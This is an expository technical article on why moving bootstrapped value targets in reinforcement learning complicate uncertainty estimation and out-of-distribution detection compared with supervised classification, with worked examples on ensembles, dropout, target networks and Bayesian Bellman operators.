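# Why moving value targets make uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised classification

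## Fixed labels, learned values and two kinds of uncertainty

In supervised classification, a model learns from labeled examples, such as a photograph labeled "cat", and the labels stay the same throughout training. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and records transitions, each consisting of a situation, the action taken, the reward received and the situation that followed. The learner must predict how much reward an action brings in the long run, but the transitions don't include a label for that. The learner has to compute the label, and the standard method uses the learner's own current estimates, which change as it learns.

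The difference matters for safety because a deployed system will eventually meet something unlike its training data. Its operators want a warning when that happens, so that the system can stop or hand control to a person. Researchers on image classification have spent a decade building such warnings, mostly as uncertainty scores computed from the trained network. Applying these scores to a network that predicts long-run reward is harder than it appears.

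### Learning a value

A *state* $s$ describes the agent's situation, an *action* $a$ is something it can do there, and a *reward* $r$ is the number it receives for doing it. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The *value function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on.

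Everything after the first step is itself a value, so $Q$ obeys a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ the action that the policy picks there, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over chance. The equation describes the true value function. To learn one, an algorithm starts from a guess and nudges it towards agreement. Q-learning, which looks for the best policy instead of judging a given one, makes this temporal-difference update after a transition:

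$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each update. The expression $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the *bootstrapped target*, which adds the observed reward to a discounted estimate of the rewards that follow.

In reinforcement learning, the target for the same transition can change as the agent learns. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) uses a grid world in which every step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and all value estimates start at zero, the target for moving from two squares away from the goal to one square away is $-1 + 0.9 \times 0 = -1$. Once the agent has learned that the last move is worth 100, the target for the same transition is $-1 + 0.9 \times 100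 = 89$.

For large problems, a neural network replaces the table of values. In a deep Q-network, a widely used design, training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and the bootstrapped target. Each training step uses a random batch of past transitions from a replay buffer. A copy of the network, frozen at an earlier point in training, supplies the next-state estimate, so the target function stays fixed until the copy is refreshed. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) compares this with ordinary regression and identifies exploration as the key difference, because the agent's own choices decide which targets it trains on. In the paper's formula, the target also differs from the measured target of ordinary regression because part of it is the output of a network that is still learning.

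### Ignorance and chance

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process and cannot be removed with more data, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can. It illustrates the difference with two questions: whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may well give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes the limiting case, in which a model knows the exact probability of every label for some input. That model would have no epistemic uncertainty there, even if the probability were spread over several labels.

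A value function is subject to both kinds of uncertainty. If an action gives a reward of 0 or 10 at random, the next reward is still uncertain after a million tries, though by then the agent knows the average very well. After only two tries, the average is uncertain too. A method for detecting unfamiliar situations should measure the uncertainty about the average and ignore the randomness of the rewards.

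Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on how the problem is described. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the coin toss as an example. An observer who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so uncertainty that had looked aleatoric would turn out to be epistemic. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) find that researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" for quantities based on density, information and variance, which need not agree. They also find that some popular formulas can be poor estimates of how much uncertainty further data would remove. A reported value of epistemic uncertainty is therefore an estimate that depends on the formula used, and it is worth checking which formula that was.

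### How a classifier flags an outsider

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling inputs like the training data from inputs that come from somewhere else. The simplest method uses the probabilities a classifier already produces. These usually come from a softmax, a function that turns the raw class scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, take the largest probability as the network's confidence and treat low confidence as a sign that the input is OOD. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they coined the name of the task, and their method still took some effort to beat five years later.

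To test a detector one needs inputs of known origin, and Hendrycks and Gimpel got them by borrowing. They trained a network on one dataset, for example the handwritten digits of MNIST, and then mixed unseen digits with images from elsewhere: letters in printed typefaces (a set known as notMNIST), photographs, random noise. The usual summary of the result is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one outsider and one familiar input at random. The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives the outsider the more suspicious score, so guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. It depends only on the ranking, and nobody has to choose a threshold first. Some of their results:

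| Training data | Outsiders | Mean confidence on outsiders | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Typeface letters | 92% | 0.85 |
| Handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| Photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| Newspaper text, word by word | Weblog text | 93% | 0.61 |

The digit network classified images of pure static as digits with an average confidence of 91%, even though static contains no digit. Its confidence was usually higher for real digits, so a real digit ranked above static nine times in ten. The detector did little better than guessing on weblogs, whose style is close to newspaper text.

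### Ensembles and dropout

A softmax probability comes from a single network, so it doesn't reflect how other networks that fit the training data equally well would have answered. Deep ensembles add those other networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks, five by default, on the same full dataset. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data. Training each network on its own resampled dataset gave worse results in their experiments; a resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Near the training data, the shared labels push the networks towards the same answers, but further away nothing does, so differences left over from their random starting weights can make them disagree.

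For classification, the ensemble averages its members' probabilities, and the entropy of that average (how evenly it spreads over the classes) serves as the uncertainty score. For a numerical output, each of the $M$ members predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$. The variance of the combined prediction, with $\mu_*$ the average of the means, then splits in two:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2$$

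The left-hand sum averages the noise that the members predict and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The right-hand sum is ensemble disagreement, which Charpentier and colleagues use as the epistemic uncertainty of a Q-value. If five members estimate an action's value as 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, their mean is 10 and their disagreement is 0.4. If their estimates are −5, 2, 10, 18 and 25, the mean is still 10, but the disagreement is about 116.

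Disagreement between ensemble members had known weaknesses even with fixed labels. On a toy regression problem with twenty data points, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the spread of five networks trained on squared error gave poorer uncertainty estimates than networks that also learned the noise variance. In their test with digits and letters, the entropy on letters rose as the ensemble grew, as it should. But the members agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1, so disagreement can miss an unfamiliar input that resembles a known class.

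Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar number from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on at prediction time and run the same input through the network many times. The average output is the prediction, and the variance of the outputs, plus a constant for noise, is the uncertainty. They justify this by proving that dropout training is approximate Bayesian inference in a particular probabilistic model, the deep Gaussian process. In a test on atmospheric carbon dioxide, they had networks extrapolate far beyond the training record. The predictions there were senseless with or without the repeated passes, but the repeated passes gave them a large uncertainty.

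Dropout takes little extra computation because it needs no extra networks. But Charpentier and colleagues point out that the spread of its predictions need not shrink as data accumulate, whereas epistemic uncertainty should. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also found that dropout was confident about some of the letter images on which their ensembles were rightly unsure.

How much either method improves on plain softmax confidence varies between studies. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects published AUROCs. When Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 photographs against images of house numbers, softmax scored 0.906 and an ensemble 0.933. Across the dataset pairs that Shafaei and colleagues tried, all three methods scored about the same, with softmax at 0.726, dropout at 0.735 and an ensemble at 0.728.

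### Confident and wrong far from the data

Uncertainty estimation can also fail in supervised classification. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the structure of ReLU networks, a very common type, makes them highly confident on inputs far from the training data. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, and the outermost pieces extend to infinity. An input moved outwards along almost any direction eventually stays on one of these pieces, where the class scores change linearly. The gap between the highest score and the rest therefore grows without limit, and the softmax turns it into a confidence approaching 100%. The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded, but Hein and colleagues could still construct noise images that received high confidence.

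*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rejects the whole approach of using a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs, because being unsure which label fits is different from being unsure whether any label fits. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an airplane a cat if the airplane shares the features that distinguish cats from dogs. Familiar photographs that show several objects, on the other hand, make a classifier unsure which label to choose, and uncertainty scores separated them from out-of-distribution images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

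Li and colleagues argue that measuring epistemic uncertainty does not help detect OOD inputs. With unlimited training images of cats and dogs, a model becomes certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty vanishes, even for images of airplanes. The argument is strongest for a model with few parameters, such as the single linear layer in their demonstration. A very flexible network could remain uncertain about airplanes however many cats and dogs it was trained on. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) still support the distinction between epistemic uncertainty and OOD detection in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. They note that the ideal OOD score is the density of OOD data at an input divided by the density of the training data there, which does not depend on labels. They then compared fourteen uncertainty methods on photographs that each carry about fifty human labels. The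 methods' ranking by OOD detection was nearly unrelated to their ranking by how well they located the model's avoidable error, with correlations of 0.18 for OOD inputs similar to the training data and 0.04 for distant ones. On a dataset of faces and ages, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47. A good AUROC for OOD detection is thus weak evidence that a score measures ignorance in the sense of avoidable error.

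### What the classifier takes for granted

In supervised classification, the dataset is complete before training begins, and its examples are modeled as independent draws from one distribution. Every member of an ensemble fits the same labels, which don't change during training. The classifier outputs class probabilities, so each prediction includes a rough measure of confidence.

A value network outputs one number per action and no measure of confidence. Sedlmeier and colleagues set the softmax detectors aside for this reason, and they built their own grid world because reinforcement learning had no counterpart to notMNIST. A year later, in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues still knew of no work applying the classification detectors to value learning, where the regression targets move.

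Moving targets are only one of several possible reasons that uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection are harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised classification. A model of house prices also lacks class probabilities, though its targets are fixed. An agent that gathers its own experience would train on shifting data even if it were given the true value of every action. Bootstrapping makes the target depend on the learner's own estimates, but it occurs alongside these other problems, so its contribution is hard to measure. The question is which of the classifier's assumptions fail for a value function, and how each failure affects the uncertainty score.

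## What moves when a value target moves

Take a chain of three states, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, after which the episode ends. The agent has only one action in each state, so its policy cannot change. Leaving $s_1$ or $s_2$ earns a reward of 0, and leaving $s_3$ earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A learner has recorded all three transitions. It starts with every value at 0 and updates the states together, each time setting every value equal to its bootstrapped target:

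| Round | Target for $s_1$ | Target for $s_2$ | Target for $s_3$ | Largest error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The target for $s_1$ is 0, then 0 again, then 0.81, even though the recorded transition, the policy, the data and the environment never changed and nothing in the chain is random. The target moved because it contains the learner's estimate for $s_2$, which was wrong until the reward at the end of the chain had propagated back to $s_2$.

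After round 2, the learner's value for $s_1$ matches its target exactly but is still off by 0.81. A second learner that started from the same values would agree with it exactly, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the error. More data wouldn't help either, since a million copies of the three transitions would produce the same table.

### Four sources of change

The estimate inside the target is one of four things that can change during training. Another is the policy, because the target uses the value of the action the policy would take next. Suppose the estimates in the next state stay fixed at 5 for going left and 8 for going right, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the policy switches from left to right, the discounted part of the target rises from 4.5 to 7.2.

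Cho, Choi and Hong (2026), in *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure this effect separately. They work with TD3+BC, an algorithm that trains a value network and a policy network on a fixed dataset. They hold the lagged copies of the value network fixed, swap the current policy $\pi$ for a slightly updated one $\tilde\pi$, and compute how far the target moves:

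$$\Delta y = \gamma\,\big[\bar Q(s', \tilde\pi(s')) - \bar Q(s', \pi(s'))\big]$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the smaller of two lagged estimates. Their method uses one policy to act and another to supply the next actions in the targets, and it penalizes the second policy for large values of $\Delta y$. The average score on fifteen simulated control tasks rose from 61.2 to 83.0, but the method also changed how the acting policy learns, so the gain can't be attributed to steadier targets alone. Cho and colleagues also study IQL, an algorithm whose targets don't use the policy network. Those targets still move because they contain a learned estimate of the next state's value. In Q-learning, the two effects are hard to separate because the maximum in the target uses the same estimates to choose the next action and to value it.

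The mix of data changes too. An agent that has learned to leave the first room of a maze starts filling its replay buffer with transitions from the second. The target of an old transition depends only on that transition and the network, so the new data affects it indirectly, because training on the second room alters weights that the network also uses for the first. Covariate shift is the supervised learning term for a change in how often different inputs occur while the right answer for each input stays the same.

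Finally, the environment can change. If someone locks a door that used to open, the recorded transition through the open door stays in the buffer, and its target becomes outdated. This is concept drift, a change in the right answer for the same input. A policy change is similar because a new policy has a new true value function, but the learner causes that drift.

| What changes | Target of an old transition | Closest term in supervised learning |
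|---|---|---|
| The estimate inside the target | Moves | None |
| The policy that picks the next action | Moves | Concept drift, caused by the learner |
| The mix of data in the buffer | Moves indirectly, through shared weights | Covariate shift |
| The environment | Becomes outdated | Concept drift |

In the chain, only the labels the learner computed for itself changed. Each state came up equally often in every round, and the correct values were 0.81, 0.9 and 1 throughout, so neither supervised term describes the change.

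Label noise is different again. Random rewards give two records of the same action different labels, but the long-run average of those labels is constant. Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, split each update of the estimates $x_k$ into two parts:

$$x_{k+1} - x_k = \alpha_k\big(\bar F(x_k) - x_k\big) + \alpha_k\big(F(x_k, Y_k) - \bar F(x_k)\big)$$

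For value learning, $\bar F(x_k)$ is the vector of exact targets, averaged over random outcomes, and $F(x_k, Y_k)$ is the version computed from a random sample $Y_k$. The right-hand part is noise, which averages to zero if the samples are independent and which smaller learning rates $\alpha_k$ reduce. The left-hand part is the movement that would remain without noise, and it accounts for every change in the chain.

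### What a lagged copy freezes

A deep Q-network's targets are computed with a lagged copy of the network, which stays frozen for a set number of updates, say 1,000. One could argue that this solves the moving-target problem, because the labels are fixed between refreshes and training becomes a series of ordinary regressions. For linear Q-learning, *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) describes the updates between refreshes as gradient steps with the target held fixed.

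The freeze covers the value of the next state. In deep Q-learning it also covers the choice of the next action, because the maximum runs over the copy's estimates. It doesn't cover the buffer, which keeps receiving new transitions, and it can't stop the environment from changing. Many algorithms never freeze the copy at all. As Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) describe in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, widely used methods for continuous control such as SAC and DDPG move the copy a little towards the current network at every step:

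$$\theta_{\text{target}} \leftarrow \tau\,\theta_{\text{online}} + (1-\tau)\,\theta_{\text{target}}$$

With $\tau = 0.005$, each update closes half a percent of the gap, so the targets move slowly but constantly.

Even a perfect freeze leaves an error at each refresh. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, analyze the case in which the values sit in a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Let $E_n$ be the largest error in the table when period $n$ begins, and $\eta_n$ the expected error that the regression in that period leaves relative to its exact targets. Then the expected error at the next refresh satisfies

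$$\mathbb{E}[E_{n+1}] \le \gamma E_n + \eta_n$$

The chain is the best case for a lagged copy because each round uses the values from the round before and fits its targets exactly, so $\eta_n = 0$. Even so, the largest error falls only from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81 before dropping to zero, which it does because the chain has an end. Without an end and with $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound takes 69 refreshes to fall to half the initial error, even if every regression is perfect. At 1,000 updates per refresh, that is 69,000 updates. If every regression leaves an error of $\eta$, the bound levels off at $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\eta$ here.

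Weissmann and colleagues also show that no fixed period is best. Early in training, a rough fit is enough because the targets are far off. Later, the fitting error dominates and each regression needs more steps. In their theory, the period should grow by a factor of $\gamma^{-2/3}$ at each refresh, or about 7% for $\gamma = 0.9$. Their experiments on a grid world and a simulated moon landing are consistent with this. Short periods sometimes failed completely, medium ones learned quickly and then stalled, and long ones were slow but succeeded. An earlier study, *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019), found a similar trade-off in simulations, with slower progress at the very beginning but smaller, less variable errors in the long run.

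Because a neural network has no separate entry for each state, a series of perfect regressions can lead away from the right answer. A textbook example has one adjustable weight $w$. The first state has the estimated value $w$, the second has $2w$, and all rewards are zero, so the right answer is $w = 0$. The data contain only the transition from the first state to the second. If $w$ starts at 1 and the discount is 0.9, the target is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, and the regression fits it exactly by setting $w = 1.8$. The next two refreshes raise the target to 3.24 and then 5.83. The estimates grow forever, even though the training error at the end of each period is zero.

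Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, study such failures with the policy held fixed. They treat lagged copies as a middle ground between ordinary temporal-difference learning, which refreshes the targets after every update, and fitted policy evaluation, which refreshes them only after finishing each regression. They find that if the learning rate shrinks towards zero, the lagged version diverges wherever ordinary temporal-difference learning does. If the learning rate stays above zero, as is common in practice, a well-chosen refresh period combined with regularization can guarantee convergence.

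The labels used between refreshes are also stale. Pleiss and colleagues tracked deep Q-networks on four simplified Atari games and found that in 97.8% of snapshots between refreshes, the current network's weights were closer to the next copy's than the frozen copy's weights were. On average, the distance was about a third smaller. So the network is usually fitting labels that its latest weights would improve. To address this, Pleiss and colleagues trained preferentially on transitions for which the frozen and current networks give compatible targets, which raised the median peak score on ten Atari games by 38%.

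*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the target under this compromise "piecewise stationary", since it still changes but less often. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the delay helps because it interrupts a loop in which raising the value of one state often raises the value of the next, which raises the target again, but the underlying causes of instability remain. The delay also leaves a problem for uncertainty estimation, because a score computed just before a refresh describes the fit to labels that the algorithm is about to replace.

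### Waiting for the full return

A learner can avoid bootstrapping by waiting until the episode ends and adding up the discounted rewards it received after each state. This sum is called a *Monte Carlo return*. In the chain, the Monte Carlo target for $s_1$ is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 1 = 0.81$ from the first round onward. With a fixed policy and a fixed dataset, value learning then becomes ordinary regression on noisy labels. This makes Monte Carlo returns useful for checking values that networks learned by bootstrapping, as Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) do in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*.

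The drawback of using full returns as targets is their higher variance. Suppose a chain has 100 steps, no discounting, and independent noise with variance 1 in every reward. A one-step target contains the noise of one reward, while the full return from the start contains the noise of all 100 and has a variance of 100. The learner also has to wait for episodes to end, which is impractical in very long tasks.

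Monte Carlo returns remove the movement seen in the chain, but they still depend on the policy. If an agent turns left at the last fork and earns nothing, the recorded return is 0. When it later learns to turn right and earn 1, that label is still correct for the old policy but wrong for the new one. The agent can discard old episodes and collect new ones, but then the label for the same state changes between batches as the policy changes.

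Algorithms can also choose something in between. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for training policies including language models, usually trains its value network $V$ on a target that a parameter $\lambda$ controls:

$$y_t = V(s_t) + \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \big[\,r_{t+l} + \gamma V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\,\big]$$

With $\lambda = 0$, only the first term of the sum is nonzero, so $y_t$ is the one-step bootstrapped target. With $\lambda = 1$, every value estimate in the sum cancels with a neighboring one or with the $V(s_t)$ in front, leaving the Monte Carlo return. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore determines whether a PPO value network has bootstrapped targets.

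### Changing the loss and keeping the target

Value networks are usually trained by regression, which makes it easy to confuse difficulties caused by regression with those caused by moving targets. Classification losses help to separate the two. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) divide the range of possible values into bins and have the network output a probability for each. The value estimate is the average of the bin centers, weighted by these probabilities. They convert each numerical target into a distribution over the bins and train the network on it with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

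The target still comes from a lagged copy. With bins centered at 0, 0.5 and 1, a simple scheme would put all the probability in the label for $s_1$ in the chain on 0 in the first two rounds. In the third round it would put 0.38 on 0.5 and 0.62 on 1, which averages to 0.81. The label moves exactly as before, even though the loss is now a classification loss.

The best version in the study, HL-Gauss, spreads each target over several neighboring bins. It clearly outperformed squared error across 60 Atari games and kept an advantage with larger networks. In one test to find out why, Farebrother and colleagues used SARSA, an algorithm whose target takes the next action from the recorded data instead of the action with the highest estimate. This fixed the policy behind the targets, and most of the advantage over squared error disappeared. They read this as evidence that classification helps with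 changing targets.

That test removes only part of the movement, though. It takes away the changing policy and the maximum, which tends to select actions whose values the network overestimates. SARSA's targets still contain a learned estimate, so they still move as they do in the chain. Another result suggests that noise contributes to the difference between the two losses. The Atari games normally repeat the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time. With this randomness switched off, the two losses performed about equally well, even though the targets still moved.

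Two further experiments involve no bootstrapping. In one, networks learned to predict arbitrary numbers from photographs while the researchers raised all the numbers in steps. Networks trained with classification losses kept more of their plasticity, the ability to go on fitting new targets. In the other, networks learned chess values from 15 billion data points that the engine Stockfish had labeled in advance. Earlier work had found that classification beat squared error on these labels, so regression has a disadvantage even when the targets stay fixed.

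Later work has refined the method without changing where the targets come from. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a naive cross-entropy loss biases the value estimates and proposes a version that recovers the mean of the target. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that researchers have widely adopted categorical value networks for learning from stored experience, including in SimbaV2 and BRC. Both algorithms still build their targets from a lagged copy of the value network.

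*Start Classifying* (2026) tests HL-Gauss without bootstrapping. It trains language models with PPO on mathematics problems, with $\gamma = \lambda = 1$ and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so each value target is 0 or 1. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 15.9% with squared error to 18.7% with HL-Gauss. A plain two-class loss reached only 15.5%, so the gain depended on how the labels were constructed, not on classification alone. The policy was still changing, but the targets contained no learned estimate, which is further evidence that the choice of loss is a separate issue from the movement of bootstrapped targets.

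The bins give a value network a set of probabilities, which it otherwise lacks, but these probabilities don't measure epistemic uncertainty. HL-Gauss typically smooths each target over about six bins, so the output should stay spread out even for a state whose value the network has learned exactly. Randomness in the targets spreads it further.

### Which systems bootstrap in 2026

Agents that learn action values from stored experience still normally use bootstrapping. Pleiss and colleagues call lagged copies of the value network the "de facto standard" in value-based reinforcement learning, despite several proposals for doing without them. *XQCfD* (2026), a method that uses earlier data and policies to speed up learning, combines a categorical loss with bootstrapped targets from a lagged copy.

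Much language-model training now does without a value network. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as widely used for reasoning models. One reason is that PPO commonly needs a value network about as large as the language model, which takes extra memory and compute. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. If correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a learning signal of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the group average is a Monte Carlo baseline that replaces the value network. DeepSeek used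 GRPO to train the specialized models that it merged into its V4 series in 2026.

A model trained this way has no value network, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs can't use the value network's uncertainty and has to use something else. Some language-model training still uses value networks, though. The PPO experiments in *Start Classifying* do, and the paper cites recent work in which a well-trained value network made training on long reasoning tasks more stable and sample-efficient.

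Some robotics methods drop the value network and others keep it. *GR2PO* (2026) applies group-based training without a value network to continuous robot control in simulation. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) keep a value function in RECAP, their method for training a robot model that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the rate of completed work and roughly halved failures. OpenTau's guide, *RECAP Training on pi0 policy*, describes a value function that predicts how many steps remain until success, sorted into 201 bins. Its labels come from complete recorded episodes, not bootstrapped estimates, so the label for a recorded moment never moves, though it still reflects how well the policy or person controlling the robot performed from that moment on.

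## What a posterior fitted to bootstrapped targets describes

Bayesian regression estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the functions that might have produced the data. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, which gives more weight to functions that fit the data well. A prediction is uncertain where the functions that still have weight differ. Many uncertainty methods in reinforcement learning apply this procedure to value functions, with bootstrapped targets as the data. Whether the result is a posterior over values depends on what a bootstrapped target measures.

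### The premise that fails

Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021), in *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, set out the usual reasoning. It begins with the premise that every number in the dataset is a noisy sample of the true value:

$$q_i = Q^\pi(s_i,a_i) + \eta_i$$

Here the noise $\eta_i$ averages to zero. Given a model of the noise, typically Gaussian, and a prior over value functions, Bayes' rule gives a posterior over $Q^\pi$. The spread of this posterior is the epistemic uncertainty about the value, and the noise in the samples is aleatoric.

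Monte Carlo returns from a fixed policy equal the policy's true value plus noise that averages out. Bootstrapped targets, $r_i + \gamma \hat Q(s'_i,a'_i)$, generally don't, because they also contain errors from the current estimate $\hat Q$, which don't average out.

The three-state chain from the previous section shows the effect. Moving from $s_1$ to $s_2$ gives no reward, and the true value of $s_1$ is 0.81. Suppose the learner's prior for this value has mean 0 and variance 1, it assumes the targets have noise of variance 1, and it has recorded the transition 99 times. While its estimate for $s_2$ is still 0, all 99 targets are 0. The posterior then has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so the true value is about eight standard deviations above the mean. Once the estimate for $s_2$ reaches 0.9, the same 99 targets become 0.81 and the posterior mean moves to 0.80.

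The error fell from 0.81 to 0.01, but the posterior's standard deviation is 0.1 both times, because in this kind of regression it depends on the number of observations and not on their values. More data would have made the early posterior worse. With 9,999 records of the transition, the true value would lie 81 standard deviations from the posterior mean.

### A posterior over Bellman operators

Fellows and colleagues keep the calculation but interpret it differently. The *Bellman operator* $\mathcal{B}$ takes any estimate $\hat Q$ and returns the average of its bootstrapped targets:

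$$\mathcal{B}[\hat Q](s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \hat Q(s',a')\big]$$

The true value function is the only bounded function that the operator leaves unchanged. A bootstrapped target is a noisy sample of $\mathcal{B}[\hat Q]$, whether or not $\hat Q$ is accurate. The learner has access to $\hat Q$, its own network, but not to the distributions of rewards and next states, so regression on bootstrapped targets gives a posterior over the operator. In the chain, "0, give or take 0.1" is a sensible estimate of $0 + 0.9 \times 0$ but a bad estimate of the value of $s_1$.

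The distribution of bootstrapped targets is a *pushforward*, the distribution that results from passing a random input, here the next state, through a function. Suppose an action earns no reward and leads to room A with probability 0.7 and to room B with probability 0.3. If the current value estimates for the rooms are 10 and 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, the target is 9 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, for an average of 6.3. If the estimate for B rises to 20, the possible targets become 9 and 18, and the average becomes 11.7. The probabilities are properties of the environment that can be estimated from data, while the values 10, 0 and 20 come from the learner. Modeling the pushforward is practical because the model only has to describe the distribution of one number, even if the next state is a whole camera image.

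Fellows and colleagues prove that this posterior behaves well as data accumulate. Their theorem takes the parameters $\omega$ of the estimate $\hat Q_\omega$ as fixed and makes three assumptions:

- The states in the data are independent draws from a distribution that covers the whole state space, or they come from a Markov chain that settles into a stable long-run distribution.
- The estimate, the prior and the model of the targets are mathematically well behaved. Among other things, values are bounded and a small change in the model's parameters changes its predictions only a little.
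- A single setting of the model's parameters fits the true distribution of targets best.

With unlimited data, the posterior then concentrates on that best setting. The posterior mean converges to $\mathcal{B}[\hat Q_\omega]$ if the model is flexible enough, and otherwise to the closest approximation the model allows. The third assumption is unrealistic for neural networks because different weights can produce the same function. In that case, the posterior spreads over several equally good settings.

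Because $\omega$ is fixed in the theorem, the posterior can become certain about $\mathcal{B}[\hat Q_\omega]$ while $\hat Q_\omega$ itself is far off, so the posterior does not measure error in the value. Even a learner that knew the operator perfectly would have to apply it repeatedly to find the true values, so the remaining gap is computational. Detecting unfamiliar states also requires uncertainty to stay high where there are no data. The theorem does not guarantee this, because its coverage assumption only lets it show that uncertainty shrinks where there are data.

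### Lagged copies as approximate inference

To find the values, Fellows and colleagues look for parameters $\omega$ at which $\hat Q_\omega$ equals the mean of its own posterior. Changing $\omega$ changes the targets and therefore the posterior, so the exact gradient includes a term for this dependence. Earlier methods omit the term, so their updates may not minimize any objective. On a counterexample by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy where ordinary temporal-difference learning diverges, the full-gradient method converged.

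For neural networks the exact posterior is out of reach, so Fellows and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble. Each member $l$ fits its targets with a penalty for straying from its own random draw from the prior. It has two sets of parameters: $\psi_l$, which fits the targets, and $\omega_l$, which computes them. The second set follows the first slowly:

$$\omega_l \leftarrow \omega_l - \beta\,(\omega_l - \psi_l)$$

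This is the gradual lagged-copy update from the previous section, with $\beta$ in place of $\tau$. If the regression gave a posterior over $Q^\pi$, the fit would not depend on $\omega_l$ and there would be no reason to keep the two sets of parameters separate. Under the operator interpretation, the fit is specific to the current $\omega_l$, and the learner needs time to reach it before $\omega_l$ changes.

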